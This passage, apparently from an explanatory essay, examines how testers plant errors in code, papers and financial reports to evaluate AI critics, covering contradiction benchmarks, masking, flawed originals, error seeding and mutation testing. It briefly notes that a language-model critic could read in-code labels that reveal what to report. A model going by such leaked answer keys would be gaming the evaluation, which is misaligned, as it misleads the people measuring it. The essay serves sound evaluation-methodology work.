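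Litvak argues that a careful reviewer would have asked whether there were any unreported measures. That seems right, but a paper doesn't make a false claim or a bad inference just by lacking this statement. The deletion is an error if the journal's reporting standard requires the statement, and otherwise it only removes useful reassurance.

If the seven deletions that every system missed were not counted as errors, the best system's score would rise from 71 out of 100 to 71 out of 93, or 76%. A tester who wants to include deletions can make clear which ones count as errors by writing down in advance what a complete paper must contain.

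Litvak spot-checked the planted errors and revised them several times, but he did not check all 100 by hand. He expects the general pattern to hold even if a few of the errors are invalid. That is plausible for the large gap between the best and worst systems, but less plausible for a difference of three or four errors.

### Whether planting a contradiction avoids the problem

A tester could try to avoid these judgements by planting contradictions. If a financial report gives the same year's revenue as €56 million on one page and €65 million on another, the tester can be sure that at least one figure is wrong without knowing the true revenue.

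Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *Beyond Imitation* to build the Contradiction Benchmark, whose errors they describe as "unambiguous evaluation targets". They had a language model map each of 257 AI conference papers as a network of claims, evidence, methods and experimental details. They then counted the links between each point and the nearest main claim, with main claims at distance 0. At each distance, they chose one point at random and had GPT-4.1 rewrite the paragraph containing it to contradict that point. This produced 1,164 edited papers, each with one rewritten paragraph.

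The weakness is that the new paragraph replaces the original, so the statement it contradicts is no longer in the paper. The edited paper contradicts itself only if the original point also appears elsewhere or follows from something else in the text.

This is usually no obstacle for a main claim, because papers repeat them in the abstract, introduction and conclusion. It can also work for a technical detail. In one paper, GPT-4.1 removed a scaling factor from an equation, and the changed equation conflicted with the paper's description of its method, which said it used scaling.

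A less convincing example comes from a paper on protecting an image-recognition model from attack. In the rewritten paragraph, a threshold changed from 0.2 to 0.5 and the number of steps from 2 to 5, along with several other experimental settings. If those settings appear nowhere else in the paper, the edited version describes an experiment that the researchers could have run. It misreports what they did, but it contains no contradiction for a reader to find.

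Teo and colleagues found that review systems caught fewer of the planted contradictions as the distance from the main claims increased. They take this as evidence that distance is a good measure of how serious an error is. However, papers may be less likely to repeat their minor points, so more of the distant edits may contain no contradiction, which would produce the same decline.

The benchmark's checks can't show which contradictions made a paper wrong. People rated how naturally the text read for 50 of the contradictions and found that 34% did not flow coherently from sentence to sentence, but they were not asked whether the paper was now wrong. The language model that scored the reviews could not determine this either, because it was told in its instructions that the paper contained the contradiction.

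Even a real contradiction doesn't show which statement is false. In one paper, GPT-4.1 changed a sentence to say that some improved algorithms had a higher computational complexity than the originals, instead of the same complexity. But when the researchers' review system read the unedited paper, it objected that the improved algorithms would need more computation. If that objection was correct, the planted sentence may be closer to the truth than the original. A critic should still notice the conflict, but it could be right to accept the planted sentence.

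Planting contradictions therefore solves part of the problem. If a tester confirms that two incompatible statements both remain in the text, the item contains an error, even if the tester doesn't know which statement is wrong. Confirming that both remain is much easier than checking whether a formula suits an experiment.

### Errors that contradictions leave out

Requiring two conflicting statements excludes many serious errors. A paper might use an unsuitable statistical test and describe it the same way throughout. It might rely on a physical constant that is wrong but never stated twice, or conclude from a correlation that one thing causes another. The requirement also excludes deletions like Litvak's, because missing information can't conflict with anything.

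*FLAWS* aims for these more consistent errors. Its instructions let the model edit several passages so that the paper still reads coherently, and its filters removed errors that were too easy, including direct internal contradictions. But the more consistent an edit is, the harder it is to show that it is an error. In the income statement above, deleting one minus sign created an error, and changing the description of profit to match eliminated it.

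Some evidence suggests that skill at finding contradictions doesn't fully carry over to other errors. Teo and colleagues' review system caught more than 70% of the planted contradictions of main claims. On 211 withdrawn papers, it found the problem that the papers' authors had given as the reason for withdrawal in 16% of cases, or 26% when a similar problem also counted. These rates are hard to compare because the withdrawn papers came mostly from mathematics and physics, while the system was designed for machine-learning papers, and some of the stated reasons were vague. Teo and colleagues nonetheless think the planted contradictions were probably easier to find than real mistakes.

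## Insertions that create a second error

An edit can plant the error that the tester wanted and break something else at the same time. Suppose a tester wants `largest` to ignore the last number in the list, and adds a line to do it:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = numbers[0]
    numbers.pop()
    for x in numbers:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

In Python, `numbers.pop()` removes the last element of a list. Given [3, 5, 7], `largest` removes the 7 and returns 5. The tester correctly records that "the function ignores the last number". But Python passes the function the caller's own list, not a copy, so the caller's list is now [3, 5]. If the program then calculates the average, it gets 4 instead of 5. If it calls `largest` again, the function also removes the 5 and returns 3.

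The shortened list is a second error, because the tester didn't intend it. It can do harm even when the recorded error doesn't. Given [3, 7, 5], the function returns the right answer, 7, but still removes the 5 from the caller's list. The one-sentence description of `largest` doesn't forbid this, but few callers would expect the function to delete anything. The tester could have planted only the intended error by looping over `numbers[:-1]`, a copy of the list without its last element.

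### One error or two

Another symptom of the recorded error does not count as a second error. The version of `largest` with the reversed comparison gives wrong answers for almost every list, but they all come from one mistake. An extra error that the tester planted on purpose does not count either, because the record lists every deliberate error.

A tester can't reliably tell symptoms from errors by checking whether one small repair removes every fault, because undoing an insertion always removes everything it did. Turning the sign round in the reversed comparison corrects all the wrong answers, which rightly suggests a single error. But deleting the added line in the `pop` version also removes both faults, though they are separate errors.

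A better question is whether someone could fully repair the recorded error and still leave the work wrong. A programmer who knows only that `largest` ignores the last number could save the number that `pop` removes and compare it with `best` after the loop. The function would then always return the largest number, but it would still shorten the caller's list, so shortening the list is a separate error.

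Whether an insertion counts as one error or several sometimes depends on how the tester words the record. *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) studied how well coding agents, language models that edit software with little supervision, repair planted defects. One insertion made a new parameter of a shared function required, which broke four calls that didn't supply it. Giving the parameter a default value repairs all four calls, which suggests a single error. But a programmer can also repair the calls one at a time. In four of its five runs, Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model in the study, stopped after fixing the one broken call that a checking tool had reported.

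When an insertion leaves four calls to a function without a required argument, the number of errors depends on how the planted one is recorded. If it is recorded as "this call lacks an argument", the other three calls are further errors, but "the function requires an argument that its existing callers don't supply" covers all four. Wynter treated the four calls as one defect. A tool got credit for detecting it by flagging any one of them, but the defect counted as repaired only when all four worked.

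### How one edit causes two errors

The `pop` line has a *side effect*: it changes something outside the function besides producing a result. Side effects can also spoil the testing of other items. In *Do Mutations of Strongly Subsuming Second-Order Mutants Really Mask Each Other?*, Diniz, Ferreira and colleagues ran many edited versions of Java programs one after another. Some versions changed a shared value, which stayed changed and could make a later version fail. They had to discard a few tests and edits, and they wrote a function to reset the dice in a Monopoly program.

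An edit can also break connections between parts of a program. A tester who plants a mistake in a calculation might also rename one of the function's parameters, and any caller that uses the old name will then crash, even after the calculation is corrected. Deleting an import (a line that makes code from elsewhere available) causes a similar lasting error if another function in the file still needs it.

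Some broken connections are only symptoms of the planted error, but they can make it much easier to find. Wynter planted three dependencies between Rust packages that violated the projects' rules about which package may use which. Each one also created a circular dependency, so the program no longer built. Removing the forbidden dependency fixes both problems, but a critic that can build the program can tell that something is wrong without knowing the rules.

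Changing one figure in a document can create a second error, because other figures may repeat it or be calculated from it. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces FinED-Bench, a test made up of 973 mostly Chinese financial documents containing 4,123 planted errors. One type of error is a wrong unit, such as a project lasting "180 hours" instead of 180 calendar days. He, Gu and colleagues warn that a unit error can also introduce a numerical inconsistency, which would happen here if "180 calendar days" still appeared on another page.

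Restoring the unit also removes the inconsistency, so by the repair test there is only one error. But FinED-Bench credits a critic only if it quotes the right sentence and names the right type of error. A critic that reported an inconsistency instead of a wrong unit would get no credit, even though it found the same mistake.

Changing a figure creates a real second error when the tester also changes another figure that depends on it. Suppose a report says revenue grew by 20%, from €50 million to €60 million. A tester changes the €60 million to €65 million and, to make the error less obvious, changes the growth rate to 30%. If the tester records only the revenue change, an editor who restores the €60 million fixes the recorded error but leaves a false growth rate.

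Deleting text can leave later passages referring to something that is no longer there. Suppose a tester deletes a paragraph from a paper to remove its explanation of which participants the researchers excluded. A later phrase such as "after these exclusions" now refers to nothing, but this is a symptom of the planted error, since restoring the explanation fixes it. If the paragraph also defined a symbol that later equations use, the deletion creates a second error, because explaining the exclusions again would still leave the symbol undefined.

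### When two errors hide each other

A second error can make the planted one harder to detect. Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, in *The Theory of Composite Faults*, describe *fault masking*, in which the effect of one fault hides the effect of another on particular inputs. In the extreme case, two faults cancel out on every input. Take the version of `largest` whose loop starts at the second number, which is also correct:

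```python
    best = numbers[0]
    for x in numbers[1:]:
```

Changing `numbers[0]` to `numbers[-1]` makes the function start from the last number and skip the first, so it returns 5 instead of 7 for [7, 3, 5]. Changing `numbers[1:]` to `numbers[:-1]` makes it skip the last number, so it returns 5 instead of 7 for [3, 5, 7]. With both changes, the function starts from the last number and compares it with all the others, so it always returns the right answer. A tester who intended one of these changes and accidentally made the other as well would have planted no error.

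Faults can also mask each other on only some inputs. Researchers in mutation testing study this with *higher-order mutants*, which combine two or more edits. *Efficiently Finding Higher-Order Mutants* (Wong, Meinicke and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three tests. One edit sends the program down the wrong branch, and the other reverses the answer it returns. With either edit alone, the program fails two of the tests, but with both it fails only one. A standard tool that uses test results to locate faults highlighted the edited line when there was one edit. When there were two, it highlighted an unchanged line instead.

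Most combinations are as easy to detect as the edits in them. Wong and colleagues searched for combinations that were strictly harder to detect. A combination qualified only if every test that detected it also detected each of its edits separately, and at least one other test detected every edit separately but missed the combination. In a Monopoly program, 366 single edits can form up to about 67,000 pairs, yet only 43 combinations of any size qualified. Masking is more common than this count indicates, because a combination had to fail at least one test to qualify, which excluded edits that cancelled out completely.

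Masking may also be more likely between a planted error and its second error than between two arbitrary edits. Wong and colleagues found that the edits in their hard-to-detect combinations usually lay in the same class and often in the same method (a function belonging to a class). *Effectively Sampling Higher Order Mutants Using Causal Effect* (2021) suggests this is because one edit is unlikely to mask another unless one of the two places in the code depends on the other. A planted error and its second error come from the same insertion, so they will often be close together and linked by such a dependency.

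One error can also hide another by preventing the code that contains it from running. Diniz and colleagues illustrate this with a program that classifies triangles and uses a number to track which sides are equal. For sides of 2, 2 and 3, one edit sets this number to −1 instead of 1. The program then never evaluates the expression that contains the other edit, and wrongly calls the triangle invalid.

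Diniz and colleagues examined 44,920 pairs of edits that were at least as hard to detect as either edit alone. In 43% of these pairs, every test that detected the pair ran only one of the two edits. They don't count these cases as masking, because the edit that never runs has no effect to hide. For someone checking an item by running it, the result is much the same as masking, because the failing tests provide direct evidence of only one error.

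### What testers do about second errors

He and colleagues' method made second errors hard to avoid at the writing stage. GPT-4o wrote each error from only a fragment of the document, and the fragment often didn't show whether a figure appeared elsewhere. GPT-4o then checked the edited fragment together with some of the surrounding text.

Five financial experts reviewed the remaining insertions. Three of them judged each one, and the majority decided. They were told to delete an insertion if the edited sentence was correct, if nobody could infer from the context that it was wrong, or if the insertion would introduce new errors. The reviewers agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89 (like Cohen's kappa, but for more than two people).

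That figure covers the reviewers' judgements as a whole, so it doesn't show how reliably they spotted second errors. They also may not have followed every instruction strictly, since the guidelines allowed at most four errors per document but the finished documents contain 4.2 on average.

Contradictions between distant passages are also hard to notice. When two finance students read 100 of the documents, they found on average 44% of the planted errors in the category that includes contradictions and miscalculations. The experts had an easier job because they knew where each edit was, but they still had to notice whether it conflicted with something many pages away.

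Wynter's study used 25 faulty *pull requests*, which are proposed sets of changes to a program. Five of them contained two or three planted defects each, 11 in total, and Wynter put these defects in separate files so that one edit could not accidentally repair two. This separation probably also reduces masking, given that the edits in Wong and colleagues' combinations were close together. Masking is still possible because code in one file can call code in another.

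Wynter also wrote an automatic check for each defect before opening the pull request, and confirmed that the check detected the defect in the changed code but not in the original. This is good evidence that the insertion introduced the recorded defect, but the checks can't reveal a second error because each tests for only one defect.

Such checks can miss errors that later builds reveal. Four of the 24 faulty pull requests that Wynter built did not compile, for reasons unrelated to the planted defects. That proportion isn't a rate of second errors, because each pull request also added a new feature, which may have caused the failure, and Wynter doesn't say whether the original programs compiled.

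Neither study gives a rate of second errors. He et al. don't report how many insertions their experts deleted for introducing new errors, and Wynter didn't look for unplanned defects systematically.

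## Errors already present in the original

Undoing an insertion removes any second error it created, but a pre-existing error, which was there before the edit, remains. This version of `largest` has one:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for x in numbers:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

It starts from zero instead of from the first number. Given [3, 7, 5], it correctly returns 7. Given [−5, −2, −9], it returns 0, which isn't even in the list, because no negative number is larger than zero. The function fails only when every number is negative, so a tester who tries a few ordinary lists will probably miss the problem. (If the specification ruled out negative numbers, there would be no problem to miss.)

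### How an old error interferes with an insertion

In the simplest case, the code contains both the old error and the planted one. For example, a tester might make the loop skip the last number by changing `numbers` to `numbers[:-1]` in the `for` line. The function now returns 5 for [3, 5, 7], and it still returns 0 for lists of negative numbers. A critic that reports only the failure on negative numbers has found a real bug but missed the planted one. Under verdict scoring, the critic gets credit for finding the planted error anyway. Matched scoring correctly records a miss, but a tester who assumes that every unmatched report is false will also lower the critic's precision score.

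An old error can also stop an insertion from having any effect. Suppose the tester wants the function to ignore negative numbers and adds a condition:

```python
        if x > best and x >= 0:
```

Requiring a number to be positive before it can replace `best` creates a bug in the correct version of `largest`. Given [−5, −2, −9], the function starts from −5, ignores −2 and returns −5. In the faulty version that starts from zero, `best` is never negative, so any number larger than `best` is already positive. The new condition therefore changes nothing, and the mutant is equivalent to the faulty original.

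The tester's record, "the function ignores negative numbers", was true both before and after the edit. A critic that objects to the starting value would probably get credit even under matched scoring, although the insertion had no effect. In a larger program, an old error can prevent the edited lines from running, for example if they run only under a mistaken condition that is never true.

Finally, an insertion can repair the old error by accident. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list, and the tester changes `best = 0` to `best = numbers[-1]`, recording that "the search starts from the wrong end of the list". Starting from the last number is harmless because the loop compares every number, so the edited function is correct for every valid list. A critic that finds nothing wrong is right, but the tester records a miss. Comparing the two versions' outputs wouldn't reveal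 the tester's mistake. Given [−5, −2, −9], the original returns 0 and the edited function returns −2, so a tester who trusts the original would conclude that the edit had broken the function.

### Answers that a reviewer called flawless

How much this matters depends on how often supposedly correct work contains errors. Some evidence comes from OpenAI's CriticGPT project, in which McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT review a large subset of the ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a contractor looked at the answer again with the critique at hand. In 24% of these cases, the contractor judged that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate replication without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers similarly poorly only 6% of the time.

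Most of these tasks did not involve code, so the 24% is not a bug rate for programs. It also covers only the answers that CriticGPT flagged, and the paper doesn't report what share of all answers that was. If CriticGPT had flagged half of them, for example, it would have found substantial problems in 12% of all answers.

The unflagged answers may also have had problems, which would make the true rate higher. But some contractors may have accepted a bad objection because the critique made it sound convincing, and McAleese and colleagues warn that invented bugs can mislead people in this way. The 6% figure is not subject to that risk, and it still means about one "flawless" answer in 17 looked seriously flawed to a second reader.

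### Faults in reference solutions

Originals taken from a benchmark's reference solutions can also contain errors, even though the benchmark's makers publish them as correct answers. HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, was for years a standard test of how well language models write code. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) reported 18 defects in HumanEval's reference solutions, affecting 11% of the problems. The researchers found them by writing their own solutions and comparing the two sets on automatically generated inputs.

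Ten of the defective solutions had faulty logic, five failed on unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were correct but slow. About 9% of the reference solutions were wrong, not counting the slow ones. One was supposed to check whether a date is valid, but it rejected 31 December 1999. If a tester edited this function to treat December as having only 30 days, it would still reject that date.

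Newer benchmarks that experts have reviewed more thoroughly also contain faults. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, which uses language models to look for inconsistencies between the parts of a benchmark task. It found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 scientific data-analysis tasks that had gone through several rounds of review, including by nine subject experts. The benchmark's creators confirmed all 12.

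Some of these defects were in the instructions or scoring scripts rather than the reference solutions. One instruction names a data file sampled at 1,000 hertz, but the reference solution reads a different file sampled at 100 hertz. It may not matter for a planted-error test which one is wrong, because a critic that sees both would be right to report the mismatch, and the tester would have no record of it.

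In BIXBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks, one reference program drops two samples that the instruction never mentions. All five language models in the audit flagged this, but the experts who had re-reviewed the task did not. Tu and colleagues suspect that the program's author had a sound reason for dropping them. They argue that task writers tend to treat the choices in their own solutions as obvious and leave them out of the instructions. A tester who uses the program as the original in a planted-error test therefore doesn't know the reasons for the author's choices.

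Checking originals this way before planting errors is cheap, but it doesn't find every existing error. The audit of 50 BIXBench tasks cost less than $15. Experts had revised 17 of those tasks, fixing 24 issues. The best single model identified 13 of these issues, and the five models together identified 20.

Mathematical problems have similar faults. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) used existing human annotations of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. These mark 88 of 997 questions (about 9%) as invalid, although the paper's introduction puts the share at about 5%. Some invalid questions are ambiguous, so fewer than 88 of the recorded answers may be wrong. Invalid questions can still change results a great deal. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on the original set and second after the revision.

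### Mistakes in published papers

Testers who plant errors in papers usually start with published work. *FLAWS*, for example, used machine-learning papers that had passed peer review. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) estimated how many mistakes such papers contain. They built a checker from GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 papers from three leading machine-learning venues. They limited it to objective mistakes, such as incorrect formulas, miscalculated tables and claims that contradict the reported results.

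The checker reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of the papers. The researchers examined all 316 reported mistakes in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263 (83%). They chose these papers at random from those where the checker had flagged a potentially substantive mistake, so its accuracy on other papers may differ.

Most of the 263 confirmed mistakes were minor, but the researchers considered 86 potentially substantive, meaning that they could change a result, affect how readers interpret it or seriously confuse them. One paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when it had about 0.3 million. The checker had no search tool, so it must have got the correct size from its training. A tester reading only the paper could easily have accepted the wrong figure.

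Even minor mistakes in the original matter. A critic that correctly points out a mislabelled table has reported a problem that isn't on the tester's list. If the test limits the number of reports, this one may also count towards the limit.

Bianchi and colleagues tested their checker on five published papers that members of the team had co-written. They made three copies of each paper and planted six mistakes in each copy. The checker found 60% of the 90 planted mistakes, but that figure ignores any mistakes already in the papers. If the five papers were typical of the 2,500, each copy also had about four existing mistakes that the checker could find.

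### Bugs missing from the record

For software, a tester could look up which bugs developers later fixed in the original and allow for them. This would help, but such records leave out many real bugs. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) took copies of 20 open-source projects as they stood on 1 January 2025. They used the projects' histories to identify 2,457 bugs present on that date that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. All the projects passed their own test suites at the start.

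Ten language models searched the code for bugs. The best configuration found 20.8% of the recorded bugs. At most 8.1% of any model's reports matched a recorded bug, and the rest would have been false alarms if the record had been complete.

The researchers therefore had a panel of other language models judge 100 reports from each of nine models. The judges had to try to demonstrate each bug by running the code on realistic input. Excluding cases they couldn't settle, they confirmed 84% of the reports that matched nothing on record as real bugs. The researchers also graded 180 reports by hand without knowing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with the panel on 93% of the 131 reports for which both reached a conclusion.

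This is good evidence that most of the unrecorded bugs are real, although the rate varied between models and was 64% to 73% for three of them. There may also be many unrecorded bugs. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made about 4,600 reports that matched nothing on record. If even half of these described real and distinct bugs, the projects had nearly as many unrecorded bugs as recorded ones.

Paina and colleagues also estimated from the pace of repairs that maintainers would fix between 5,200 and 9,400 of the original bugs within five to ten years. Some of the others may never seem worth fixing, but a critic would still be right to report them, and a tester would need to know about them to interpret the critic's reports.

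The record itself contained errors. The researchers examined 100 of the recorded bugs by hand and rejected 12. A language model rejected 17 of the same 100. The two agreed on only 6 rejections, barely more than they would have by chance, so the researchers kept all 2,457 bugs.

Code review doesn't guarantee a clean original either. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected bugs that developers discovered only after accepting a change into their project. The best AI reviewer mentioned 64.2% of these bugs in its first five comments. If a tester had used the accepted changes as clean originals before anyone discovered the bugs, many of the reviewer's correct comments would have looked like false alarms.

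A tester could also write originals for the test, but these can have unintended faults too. The Juliet test suite is a collection of small programs for assessing tools that look for security flaws. According to NIST's *Juliet 1.3 Changes From 1.2*, the US National Security Agency developed it, and version 1.2 had 86,864 test cases. Each case targets one type of flaw, but the suite's user guide, *Juliet Test Suite v1.2 for C/C++*, warns that "other, unrelated flaws may be incidentally present".

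Each case targets one type of flaw, so testers can score a tool only on reports of that type and set aside the rest. Some cases also label unintended flaws in the code. In a Java example reproduced in the dataset *code reviewer demo*, the planted flaw is a loop that runs one step too far. One of the corrected versions has a branch that can never run, and a comment marks it as incidental dead code, so a tester can recognise a report of this branch as true but irrelevant. If the critic is a language model, it can read in the comment what to report, so the tester should keep such labels in a separate file.

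### Using planted errors to count the old ones

*Error seeding*, which the IBM computer scientist Harlan Mills proposed in 1972, is a way to estimate how many errors a program already contains. Testers plant errors, called seeds, in the program and ask reviewers to find as many errors as they can. The share of seeds the reviewers find indicates what share of the program's own errors, called natural errors, they have probably found.

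Suppose a tester plants 20 seeds and the reviewers find 15 of them, along with 6 natural errors. They found three quarters of the seeds, so if they also found three quarters of the natural errors, there were 8 to begin with:

natural errors found × seeds planted ÷ seeds found = 6 × 20/15 = 8.

Two natural errors therefore probably remain in the program.

Suppose that 4 of the 20 seeds weren't errors, and that the 15 the reviewers found were all real. The reviewers then found 15 of 16 real seeds, so the estimate should be 6 × 16/15 = 6.4. The faulty seeds raised it by a quarter, but they raised the estimated number of errors left to find from 0.4 to 2, which would matter more to a team deciding whether to keep looking.

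An insertion that repairs a natural error removes one of the errors the tester is trying to count. The tester also has to confirm that the 6 natural errors are real, since any false alarm among them would raise the estimate.

The figures from Bianchi and colleagues allow a rough estimate of this kind. Their checker reported 4.66 mistakes per paper, and if 83% were real, it found about 3.9. It also found 60% of the planted mistakes, which suggests about 6.5 real mistakes per paper (3.9 ÷ 0.6). The researchers don't make this calculation, but they say their count is probably too low because the checker misses some mistakes.

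Error seeding assumes that seeds and natural errors are equally easy to find. If the reviewers in the first example had found three quarters of the seeds but only half of the natural errors, there would have been 12 natural errors, not the estimated 8. The estimate is too low when seeds are easier to find than natural errors, and too high when they are harder to find.

There are reasons to doubt this assumption for language models. When McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT mostly on code with planted bugs, it learned not to report many types of error that were rarer among those bugs. Its performance relative to ChatGPT was better on planted bugs than on bugs that people had found in real answers. Testing it on planted bugs like those it trained on would therefore probably overstate how many natural bugs it finds.

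The bugs in *PROBE* also suggest that the choice of seeds affects the estimate of natural bugs. Wrong arithmetic and comparisons made up 18.5% of the models' reports, but only 9.9% of the bugs that maintainers fixed. Failures to handle a supported kind of input made up 7.7% of the reports and 18.0% of the fixed bugs. The reversed comparison in `largest` belongs to the first group. It is also easy to plant, because it takes a one-character change, while removing support for a kind of input usually means finding and deleting the code that handles it. A tester who uses mostly simple edits as seeds may therefore underestimate the number of natural bugs.

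If testers make a separate estimate for each type of error, they only need to assume that planted and natural errors are equally easy to find within each type. Litvak suggests a similar method for working out which types of error are most common in real papers. If review systems catch only 10% of the planted errors of one type, he would assume that papers contain ten times as many errors of that type as the systems report.

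Estimating each category separately makes little difference for the mistakes that Bianchi and colleagues counted. Their checker found between 54% and 67% of the planted mistakes in each of four categories, and the four estimates add up to about 6.3 mistakes per paper, instead of the 6.5 given by a single estimate. Litvak points out that the method fails when reviewers find none of the planted mistakes of some type, because it would then require dividing by a catch rate of zero.

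## Checking insertions by running the code

When the edited work is a program, the tester can run it. The simplest check is to run the project's own test suite on both the original and the edited version and compare the results.

### The standard check

The check has four steps:

1. *Run the original.* It should pass every test.
2. *Build the edited version.* It should compile, or at least start if the language has no separate compiling step.
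3. *Run the same tests on the edited version.* At least one should fail.
4. *Trace the failure to the edit.* The failing test should run the edited lines, the wrong result should fit the record, and the test should pass again once the tester undoes the edit.

Suppose the tests for `largest` expect 7 for [3, 7, 5], 4 for [4, 4] and −2 for [−5, −2, −9]. The original passes all three. The version with the reversed comparison returns 3, 4 and −9, so two tests fail. Each wrong answer is the smallest number in its list, as predicted in the record. Restoring the "greater than" sign makes the tests pass again.

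Each step supports one of the assumptions behind a clean item, but none of them proves it.

| Step | Assumption it supports | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The original passes | The work was correct before the edit | The original may have errors that no test looks for |
| The edited version compiles | The edit makes the work wrong in one way only | The edit may have added a second error that doesn't stop the program compiling |
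| A test fails | The edit makes the work wrong | The test may reject correct behaviour |
| The failure traces back to the edit | The record describes the error accurately | The edit may have other effects that no test looks for |

For example, the version of `largest` that uses `pop` fails a test that expects 7 for [3, 5, 7], as predicted in its record. If no test checks the caller's list afterwards, the tester won't learn about the second error.

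Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) used a version of this check on a large scale in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*. To test whether a language model's internal activity distinguishes correct programs from incorrect ones, they needed pairs of programs that differed only in a bug. They made small rule-based edits to the reference solutions of HumanEval and BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks that use outside libraries. They kept only the edits that made a test fail, which left 27,928 mutants for BigCodeBench and 4,566 for HumanEval.

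A failing test doesn't show that a bug is plausible. Subtracting one string from another crashes a Python program, so an edit that does this would easily pass a check that only requires a test to fail. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore blocked such edits before running any tests.

They also had a language model rewrite the faulty programs in a different style without changing their behaviour. A rewrite could accidentally repair the bug or replace it with another, so they kept only rewrites that failed in the same way as the programs they came from. This left 9,585 rewrites for BigCodeBench and 1,262 for HumanEval. Comparing the failures takes little effort and can catch a second error, but only if that error changes the result of some test.

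### Why a failing test does not prove an error

A correct edited version can reliably fail a test that the original passes, either because the test is stricter than the specification or because the original contains a mistake that the test treats as correct.

*SWE-Mutation* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that grades test suites written by language models on how many planted bugs they detect. Claude Sonnet 4 made its 2,636 mutants from the reference solutions to 800 real programming tasks. Each mutant had to compile and fail at least one of the reference tests that had exposed the task's original bug. Some of the mutants can fail these tests because the tests are too strict.

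One of the permitted edits rewords an error message, for example from "Resource not found" to "The requested item does not exist". A test that checks the exact wording then fails, although Sun and colleagues label the two messages semantically equivalent. The edit is an error if another program relies on the wording. If none does, a critic that accepts the new message is right, and the tester wrongly records a miss.

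An original program and its tests can share a mistake. Suppose a shop's rules give a discount on orders of €100 or more, but the programmer wrote `total > 100` and then created the tests by recording what the code returned. One test therefore passes only if an order of exactly €100 gets no discount. A tester who changes the comparison to `total >= 100` makes that test fail. The insertion passes all four steps, and the tester records a bug at the €100 boundary, but the edit has corrected the program.

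To avoid this problem, the tester has to compare the specification with the original before planting an error. If the two contradict each other, as in the ScienceAgentBench task whose instruction and solution used different data files, the tester has to decide which is right or leave the task out.

Sun and colleagues assume that their reference solutions and tests are correct, but acknowledge that even well-maintained projects can contain errors. Ribeiro and colleagues took their originals from HumanEval, where some reference solutions are wrong, so those originals may also contain errors.

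### Failures caused by chance

A *flaky test* sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. It may depend on the time of day, a network connection, random numbers or the order in which the tests run. Even rare failures add up in a large suite. If each of 1,000 tests fails by chance once in 10,000 runs, an edit that doesn't change the code's behavior has about a 10% chance of failing at least one test and looking like a bug.

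The remedy is to run both versions several times and accept a failure only if the same test always fails on the edited version and never on the original. But this rule also discards real bugs that appear only some of the time. For example, one kind of edit in *SWE-Mutation* makes separate objects share stored data, so a test's result can depend on what ran before it.

Time limits cause a related problem. *Mutation Testing Optimisations using the Clang Front-end* (2022) explains that testers have to stop any mutant that runs too long, because some edits make a program loop forever. But a harmless mutant can also exceed the limit if the computer is busy. An edit that makes the program ten times slower without changing its answers is harder to classify, since it is a bug only if the specification covers speed.

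The software that runs the code can be at fault too, as in a hardware benchmark where artifacts of the simulator produced false labels.

### What testers lose by keeping only killed mutants

An edited version that passes its tests may still contain a bug, as the projects in *PROBE* did. Ribeiro and colleagues nonetheless discarded the edits that passed, calling them "semantic equivalents". This removes every equivalent mutant, but also every real bug that the tests miss.

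A study of Java programs lets us estimate that loss. In *Equivalent Mutants in the Wild*, Kushigian, Kaufman and colleagues (2024) generated mutants with a rule-based tool and classified 1,992 surviving mutants from seven projects by hand. In code that the tests ran, 192 of 1,289 survivors (15%) were equivalent, compared with 23 of 703 (3%) in code that no test ran.

From these samples, Kushigian and colleagues estimated the number of equivalent mutants in each project. Their estimates add up to about 12,300 of the 407,628 mutants generated for the seven projects. The tests killed 249,330 mutants and left 158,298 survivors. Discarding all the survivors would remove the 12,300 equivalent mutants, but also about 146,000 that changed the program's behaviour, which is about 37% of all the mutants that did so. Some of those changes might be acceptable under a loose specification.

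The loss depends heavily on the tests. They killed 80% of the mutants in the project Lang but only 28% in Chart, where nearly half the mutants were in code that no test ran.

The mutants that remain are not a random sample of bugs, because they all cause failures on inputs that the tests use. Suppose a tester plants 100 real bugs and the tests expose 63 of them. If a critic finds 80% of the exposed bugs and 50% of the others, its recall on all 100 is 69%, but a tester who keeps only the exposed bugs will report 80%. If the critic were better at finding the bugs that tests miss, the reported figure would be too low.

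This matters for code review because developers often run their tests before asking for a review. They can fix the bugs the tests expose, so the reviewer is mostly needed for the ones the tests miss.

Sun and colleagues partly address this by choosing mutants that get past weak tests. They had a language model write ten test suites for each task. They took the mutants that more than three of these suites failed to detect and kept the half that were hardest to detect. When seven language models wrote test suites from scratch, the suites detected 40% of these mutants on average, compared with 71% of simple rule-based ones.

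These mutants are harder to detect, but each one still had to fail a reference test, so the benchmark leaves out bugs that the reference tests miss. Selecting mutants that pass weak tests may also favour edits like the reworded error message, since a sensible test wouldn't check the exact wording.

The reference tests strongly affect which mutants are selected. In a trial on 100 of the tasks, when the model could edit the code anywhere, 84% of its mutants were valid code, but only 15% failed one of the required tests. After the researchers limited the model to the relevant files and showed it which code those tests ran, 69% failed one. Some of the mutants that failed no required test were probably real bugs in other parts of the program.

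### Finding an input that exposes the bug

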